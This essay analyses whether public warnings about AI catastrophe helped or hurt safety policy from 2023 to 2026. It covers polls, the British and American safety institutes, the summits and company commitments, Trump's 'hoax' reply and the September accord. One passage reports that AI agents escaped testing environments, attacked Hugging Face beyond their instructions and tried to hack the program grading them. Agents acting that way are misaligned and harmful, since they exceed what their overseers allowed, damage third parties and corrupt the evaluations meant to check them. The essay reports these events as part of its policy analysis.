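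The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that some of the anger at data centers is about AI itself. In the survey, 57 percent of voters preferred a local ban on data centers to allowing them with no special rules for AI. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative included safety standards, protection against extreme risks and help for displaced workers. But because the question combined these promises, the help for workers might have changed as many minds as the safety standards. Voters were also less divided by party than their representatives in Congress, with 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans willing to accept a data center with these protections.

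### Whether "AI safety" is now a Democratic label

Leicht wrote in early 2025 that AI safety policy had become associated with Democrats, but he was describing how Republicans in Washington saw the groups and experts who worked on it. Voters had not made the same connection by September 2026. A New York Times/Siena poll found that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI, which *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) calls the only good news for Republicans in the poll. Most voters feared AI, so they would probably have preferred Democrats to manage it if they had thought of AI safety as a Democratic cause.

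Some Republicans still want to claim the issue for their party. Two days after the midterms, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer argued that the party had lost ground on AI safety but could win the issue back by 2028 if it wrote Trump's AI accord into law (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

The election may still have made AI safety look more like a Democratic cause. Public First wanted politicians in both parties to take responsibility for AI safety and spent money supporting candidates from both, but most of the winners it can now call allies are Democrats. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Susan Collins, a Republican who had urged a balance between AI's promise and its risks, lost her Senate seat in Maine. Republicans still in Congress may conclude that supporting AI safety didn't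 help their colleagues keep their seats, although opposing regulation didn't protect anyone either.

Publicity is a weak explanation for the partisan divisions that have appeared. In 2023, when the warnings were newest, conservatives were as afraid of extinction as liberals, and Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life. The gaps that opened later are largest on questions about Trump, smaller on the seriousness of the risks and trust in companies and regulators, and smallest on the safety rules that advocates campaigned for. That pattern fits a reaction to Trump and his allies better than a reaction to the advocates, although the advocates' work with the Biden administration may have contributed.

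## Whether quiet work was still possible after ChatGPT

AI risk advocates could say nothing about catastrophe to anyone outside their field, persuade officials and companies privately, or campaign to the public. Arguments about the early caution often leave out the second option. Karnofsky and most of the other cautious writers recommended private persuasion rather than silence, so the early caution looks much better if private persuasion could still work once everyone had heard of AI.

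### What silence could have achieved

Silence from AI risk advocates might have kept extinction out of politics for longer, but it could not have kept AI out. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and politicians had to have something to say about them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes how residents of Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan fought data centers over the environment and their electricity bills, with progressives and Trump supporters on the same side. It also describes a popular debate in 2025 about machines replacing writers, teachers and programmers. AI risk advocates play no part in this account. By 2026, though, some safety groups were running advertisements about children, so advocates contributed less to these everyday worries about AI in 2025 than they did later.

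Officials had similar priorities. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the G7 countries' main concern about AI in 2026 was child safety. Their ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control over AI. In the United Nations consultation, 518 submissions contained the word "cyber" and 15 contained "superintelligence".

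Silence would also have left company executives to explain the danger. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) recounts that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei visited Rishi Sunak at Downing Street in May 2023. The official summary, quoted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, lists "existential threats" among the subjects they discussed. If all independent advocates had stayed silent, Sunak would probably still have heard about extinction that spring, but only from people who were selling AI.

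### Safety researchers in the British government

Private persuasion was clearly still possible in 2023, and it went furthest in Britain. In June the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new £100 million AI taskforce. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth publicly invited safety researchers to get in touch, an invitation repeated in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*.

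When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years of it and had interrupted a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them. Some came from DeepMind and Microsoft, others from safety organizations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. David Krueger helped plan the research. Bengio and Paul Christiano, who used to run a safety team at OpenAI, joined an advisory board that also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

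In October, Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce* raised the figure for the taskforce's combined experience to 150 years. Such a total can make a small team look large, since one professor can add a decade or more, but the taskforce did grow. It soon became Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had more than 30 technical researchers about a year later.

The institute has since survived a change of governing party and been renamed. It has people who understood the danger working inside a government to test AI models, which is close to what supporters of quiet work had hoped for. But it did not bring binding rules, and it needs companies' agreement to test their models.

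### Testing under a government that disliked the word "safety"

The American institute faced a less friendly government. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept the agreements, renegotiating them to fit the AI Action Plan.

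In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often weakened or removed a model's safeguards so that the testers could see what it was able to do. The announcement presented this as national security work that would also help officials follow international competition in AI.

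Researchers could therefore keep testing models under a hostile government if they described the work differently, but the new description also affected which tests the government wanted. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. This measurement would also be useful to someone worried about losing control of AI, because an AI that tried to escape might need to hack, although it would not show whether the AI was likely to try.

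The order also left testing voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Companies could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

By then the center was in trouble. In April the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House forced Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The department's official explanation, quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, was that it had decided to "move in a different direction".

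Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director.

The center had also stopped publishing, after officials told it in June to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's order. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. By November the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House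 might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring more money to the center, whose budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of the British institute's.

### Who defended the work

Private access depends on a few people, and they can change their minds or lose their jobs. Early in 2026 Anthropic was out of favor with the administration over its dispute with the Pentagon. Then it developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave access to only about 40 organizations. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took the concern seriously and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). If Bessent or Wiles had been less interested, Anthropic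 might have stayed shut out for much longer.

When officials stopped the center's reports, it had few defenders, and they had their own interests. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before, but it was also one of the companies the center was testing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center publish again. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that the center helped America compete and had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models. His support is good evidence that describing safety work as competition can win Republican allies. But the letter did not get the reports published, and the center had still not resumed publishing in November.

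Voters played almost no part in this. Few people had heard of the office, and no coalition fought for it like the one that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. Americans supported government testing, but nobody had turned that support into pressure on the officials who ran the tests.

Transformer calls insiders' successes fragile, citing Biden's executive order and the delays to the EU's AI Act. The European example is partly evidence against this. Safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies had pushed for the act's requirements on transparency and adversarial testing, and the rules for general-purpose models survived the delays. Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, whereas changing the European rules would take new legislation. Quiet work may therefore last longer when it produces a law, even one most voters have never heard of.

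A law still needs officials willing to enforce it, and Segerie doubts they will do so without public interest in AI risk. Segerie points to the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that officials have rarely enforced strongly. The AI Office's early demands for information from OpenAI and Anthropic are more encouraging, but they followed hacks that had already made headlines.

Journalists can also make private work harder, as they did when they revealed who was paying for AI fellows in Congress. But in 2026 they reported the halt to the center's publications and its new links to the White House. Budd wrote to the White House in response to such reports, so in this case publicity helped the people doing quiet work.

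### Whether public alarm opened the door

Supporters of campaigning can argue that private persuasion worked in 2023 only because the public was already alarmed. Hogarth's appointment is their best example. In April 2023 he warned in a widely read Financial Times article that the race to build "God-like" AI could at worst destroy the human race. The government appointed him to chair its AI taskforce two months later, as TIME's *Ian Hogarth* recounts. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) quoted the extinction statement in its report on the appointment. The department's only expert had also arrived after the open letter calling for a pause.

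But all of this happened after ChatGPT's release, which had given ministers a reason to want expertise. The government launched the taskforce before it chose a chair, and Hogarth would have been a plausible choice even without the article, because he had invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. The article may explain why the job went to someone worried about extinction, but it is a weaker explanation for why the job existed. The choice of chair still mattered a great deal, because another chair might not have recruited from safety organizations.

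American events suggest that officials can become alarmed without a campaign. Bessent was reacting to what a new model could do. The same may be true of the May 2026 agreements, which the center announced within weeks of the first reports about Mythos. The August 2024 agreements are harder to interpret because the fight over SB 1047 was at its height. OpenAI was arguing for federal rules instead of the bill, so it had a reason to show it would cooperate with federal testers. If that influenced its decision, Elmore was right that outside pressure gives private negotiators something to bargain with.

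Supporters of caution reply that alarm later ended the access it had created. Leicht's account of Washington in 2025 supports them, since officials had stopped treating safety experts as neutral after the fight over SB 1047. Burns's removal is much weaker evidence, because the White House reportedly objected to his connection with Anthropic, not to any public campaign. Working inside AI companies was one of the main forms of quiet work, and it was what made Burns unacceptable. Nobody reported such an objection to Fall, but the center still lost its freedom to publish under his leadership.

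Advocates who rely on private access also have to compete with companies that have more of it. Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's survival. According to the New Statesman (2026), he was also the guest at a November 2024 meeting of Keir Starmer's cabinet, where ministers facing budget cuts agreed on the government's commitment to AI. In Brussels, Google had almost as many senior meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as all civil society groups combined. A public campaign can partly make up for advocates' weaker access, because politicians need votes as well as advice.

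There was still plenty of quiet work to do in 2026. Segerie estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met at international forums didn't know that serious people considered AI a major danger. As far as he knew, his think tank, CeSIA, was the first organization to brief three major international institutions privately on loss of control. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that Leicht's description of politicians who think they already understand AI fits Washington better than the United Nations.

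Those conversations would have to be frequent. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective persuasion methods tested, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone in the middle of public opinion past only about 3 percent of the population. Officials who have never thought about the subject may be easier to persuade than voters with settled views, but a single half-hour meeting is unlikely to change much.

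Persuading officials is also not enough to make them act. Segerie thinks advocates need to change both officials' beliefs and their incentives. Of the roughly 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed the subject, he counted only about three who would push for safety even if it hurt them. More private briefings could get more members to discuss the subject publicly, but without pressure from voters, most would still have little to gain by pushing for safety.

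## What public attention gained, set against what it cost

Less than eight months after the open letter of March 2023, 15 companies had made safety promises to the White House, and 28 countries had agreed at a summit in Britain that AI could do catastrophic harm. Advocates who defend the publicity often credit it with these results, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of ChatGPT, which came out before the letter, and of the private briefings company executives were giving the same politicians. Critics who blame the publicity for the backlash face the same difficulty.

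### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. They promised to let outside experts test their models before release, share information about dangers, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and help people recognize AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the next year.

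Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies with good security have reasons not to describe it, so that average may understate what companies do.

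The Biden administration would probably have asked companies for some promises even without the warnings. Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, before the extinction statement, and several of the commitments dealt with privacy, bias and fake content, which had worried officials for years. The warnings more plausibly explain why companies also promised to test whether their models could help with biological weapons and hacking. Wiener later built SB 53 around what companies had already agreed to do, which gave some of these promises legal force.

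### The summits and what they produced

Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement and two weeks after the heads of three AI companies visited Downing Street. Either the statement or the visit could have influenced him. At Bletchley Park that November, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

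Many of the governments at Sunak's 2023 summit met in Paris in 2025 to discuss AI again, but the hosts wanted investment, and catastrophe received much less attention. The release of ChatGPT alone would therefore probably have led to a summit, but not necessarily one about catastrophic risk. Someone had to persuade Sunak to choose that subject, though private advisers may have done as much to persuade him as the public warnings did.

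Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, of the evidence on AI's dangers. The first full edition, which had 96 expert contributors, appeared in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. A second followed in February 2026. An official who doubts a campaigner can consult the report instead, but it is hard to find a decision that it changed.

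The British and American safety institutes, also announced around the time of the Bletchley summit, have done more practical work. Both still test models, although the American one no longer has a permanent director or the freedom to publish.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish plans saying at what level they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published such safety policies.

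This is the gain that most directly concerns how companies build AI. The summits helped spread the idea, but it came from quiet work that METR's researchers contributed to, and Anthropic had published such a policy before either summit. Anthropic was also one of the first companies to make the most demanding promise, which was to stop developing models if it could not control their risks. It has since dropped that pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

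### More people, and somewhat more money

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers roughly doubled, from 300 to 600. The number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs rose from 100 to 500, though some of that growth may come from better counting, because it is harder to decide who belongs in that group.

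The field was growing before 2023, and many of the new recruits had seen for themselves what chatbots could do. Publicity probably contributed more to the growth in policy work, because governments that had promised to act on AI risk needed people who understood it. AI companies also grew enormously over the same years, so safety researchers may now be a smaller share of everyone working on advanced AI.

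Donors were slower to respond. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in late 2024 that funding had not kept up with the growth in the number of people in the field since ChatGPT. The largest new source of funding was public money. Britain initially committed £100 million to its taskforce, far more than most private donors had ever given to the subject, and its government had been hearing about the danger both publicly and privately.

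### The escaped agents and a resignation

For two years after Seoul, most of the attention came from state laws, elections and anger about data centers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their AI models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. In the more serious case, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and they tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and both companies paused some tests while they improved monitoring.

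On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Researchers had left both companies over safety before, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

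### The call to "pace the frontier"

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

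Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, and proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each company. Anthropic committed to allow this whether or not anyone else did.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. Some of this would need government help because of antitrust law.
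- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify that they were keeping them.

Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. In Karnofsky's terms, competing executives had publicly adopted the caution frame.

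Not every executive agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown. His company sells chips to all the laboratories, so it would probably lose sales if AI development slowed.

### Trump's "hoax" reply

Trump was in Ireland when reporters first asked him about the proposal. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

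He went much further the next day, 14 September. AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026) quotes posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described attempts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called Huang during an interview at a technology conference and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

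Vance and Mike Johnson, the House speaker, supported Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Trump also wrote that Xi Jinping had just said China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, but he did not say where Xi had said this (Stan, 2026, *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*). Later that month, Xi visited Washington and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that even China's leader contrasted with Trump.

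### What the September accord binds anyone to do

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the technology companies over lunch at the White House and announced an accord. He signed it along with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) reports that the text is one page long. The accord calls for four layers of protection inside each company. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists these as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The auditors would check whether the controls work as intended and report to a committee of directors. The companies also agreed to work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".

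The accord is voluntary, so it does not legally oblige any company to take its four steps, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the terms might face a complaint for deceiving customers, but the government would have to bring it, and the president had just praised the companies for "self-policing". The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

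None of the four steps slows AI development. The independent audits resemble a weaker version of Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the accord does not provide the government coordination on speed that he wanted. Amodei signed it, then told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The same day, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology and said he did not want to cooperate too much with China because America was ahead.

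The scores for the 2023 commitments show that companies disclosed about half of what they should have and did worst where outsiders found it hardest to check. Future disclosure may be similar, though regular audits could improve it if the auditors are independent and someone publishes their findings.

Trump said he might appoint about ten people to watch over AI safety and would soon name someone to oversee the accord. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing an intelligence official suggests that Trump saw AI partly as a security problem, but it did not make the accord enforceable.

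The accord was still a change from two weeks earlier, when Trump had said he was the only guardrail AI needed. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears, and an election was five weeks away, so voters' fear is the most likely reason for the change. But The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Executives with that kind of access had a good chance of getting an agreement they could accept.

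### Whether earlier warnings helped the laboratories' call

Earlier publicity could have made the executives more believable. Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Musk had signed the open letter, so none of them could have invented the fear in September 2026 to protect their market position that year. A chief executive who first mentioned the danger while preparing to sell shares would have looked more suspicious.

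But a long record of warnings helps only if the speaker has acted on them, and these signatories had spent three years building more powerful AI after signing. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was boasting to investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

Amodei also rejected a pause, the main public demand of 2023. He wrote that it would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI could go wrong. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, the campaigners asked for a pause too early, although their warnings could still have been useful.

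Most of what persuaded people in September seems to have been new. Both of Amodei's reasons were developments from that summer. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, linked the surge of attention to Coxon's post and the executives' statements, although the Center had published the extinction statement and might be expected to emphasize its own work. Quiet work contributed too. METR existed because researchers had spent years learning how to test models, and without it Amodei would have had fewer evaluators to invite in.

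The vocabulary of the dismissal came from several places. "Hoax" was Trump's word. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put fears about AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the charge of regulatory capture, by contrast, came from earlier fights over AI, and Amodei acknowledged in his essay that people had accused him of "doomerism" and capture. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the latest panic was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election.

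Earlier publicity therefore gave Trump's allies some ready-made replies, but Trump probably didn't need them to reject a slowdown. He cared about the data centers, the stock market and the race with China, and Basu thinks he saw the AI boom as his own achievement. He would have had those reasons even without the publicity.

Trump's reaction fits Karnofsky's account of how warnings can fail. Trump thought AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", ordered officials to call it "super intelligence", and said there would be no second place in the race with China. He had accepted that AI would be powerful but rejected the claim that it was dangerous. But he had favored racing long before September, so the warnings failed to change his view rather than creating it.

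### Gains and costs compared

The entries on publicity's contribution are rough judgments based on the evidence about each event, and someone who weighs that evidence differently could reasonably change several of them.

| | Publicity's likely contribution | State in December 2026 | Who could undo it | Effect on how AI is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gains** | | | | |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Moderate | Partly kept; some now in state law | Companies, except where law applies | More testing before release |
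| Bletchley declaration | Moderate | Still on paper, with less attention from governments | Any signatory can ignore it | Little directly |
| Safety institutes | Moderate | Both still testing; the American one weakened | Each government | Finds dangers before some releases |
| Seoul commitments | Moderate | Many published plans; Anthropic's pledge to halt withdrawn | Each company | Companies define dangerous abilities in advance |
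| More researchers | Small to moderate | Still growing | Nobody quickly | Better methods of testing and control |
| September accord | Small for 2023's warnings, large for 2026's alarm | Too new to judge | Each company | None yet clear |
| **Costs** | | | | |
| "Doomer" label and a larger e/acc | Moderate | Still in use | Nobody in particular | Little directly |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Small | Weaker laws in three states | State legislators | No legal ban on unreasonably risky releases |
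| Loss of trust among Republican officials | Moderate | Continuing, with exceptions | Officials and advocates, slowly | Weaker federal oversight |
| Federal turn to competitiveness | Small | Continuing | A president or Congress | No federal duty to report safety tests |

A single person or company can easily cancel most of the gains. A board can withdraw a promise, and a president can change what a testing office does. The damage to reputation is harder to undo because nobody controls it. No official can stop people from using the word "doomer", and an expert who has lost an official's trust may need years to regain it. Supporters of caution are right that this difference matters.

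Some gains from public attention are hard to reverse. A researcher who learned how to test for dangerous abilities in 2024 can still do so under a hostile government, and 1,100 people keep their knowledge when a president calls their subject a hoax. Laws also last longer than promises, which is a reason to count turning voluntary commitments into state law as a larger gain than the original announcement at the White House.

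Public attention has also had more visible effects on how companies build AI. Companies now routinely test whether their most advanced models can help with weapons and hacking, and the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the company was sometimes choosing not to train a model at all. Advocates can claim only part of the credit, because after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI had strong reasons of its own for caution, including possible legal trouble.

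The losses are mostly rules that never took effect, which are harder to see than the gains. If SB 1047 had become law, companies might have built stronger controls before the summer of 2026, or they might have satisfied the auditors and suffered the same escapes. Nobody can count the accidents that a law would have prevented if it had taken effect, so a comparison based on visible effects probably makes the publicity look better than it was.

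### How the date changes the answer

In December 2023 the publicity looked like a clear success. Governments had held a summit about catastrophic risk, Biden had ordered companies to report their safety tests, and both institutes were starting work. The harm was mainly insults, quarrels and the confusion around Altman's dismissal. Someone who had predicted that advocates would be ridiculed and that officials would refuse to listen would have looked wrong.

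By February 2025 the same person would have looked far-sighted. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Vance had told an international summit that he was not there to talk about safety. Most of the remaining gains were voluntary, and the government most able to enforce them had lost interest. Leicht argued against the old methods of safety policy that month, when the evidence against them was strongest.

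As of December 2026, the record is mixed, but it favors publicity more than it did in early 2025. U.S. states have laws on advanced AI, European officials can fine its developers, and the heads of leading laboratories have publicly asked for slower progress. Congress has not passed a binding federal AI law. Still, Gold (2026) found in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the industry was preparing for a Democratic Congress even before the election.

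These reversals are weaker evidence about the early caution than they seem. Early 2025 looked so bad mainly because of an election, and the picture improved in 2026 mainly because of escaped agents. Advocates caused neither. If publicity were the main influence on how governments treated AI risk, the periods of greatest attention should have been either the best or the worst for safety policy. But attention was high in both 2023 and 2026, and the White House welcomed the subject in 2023 and called it a hoax in 2026.

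People were still listening when the agents escaped, after three years of warnings. One early worry had been that advocates would use up the public's attention in 2023, leaving people bored or cynical by the time real incidents occurred. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, days after Trump's posts, 55 percent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good.
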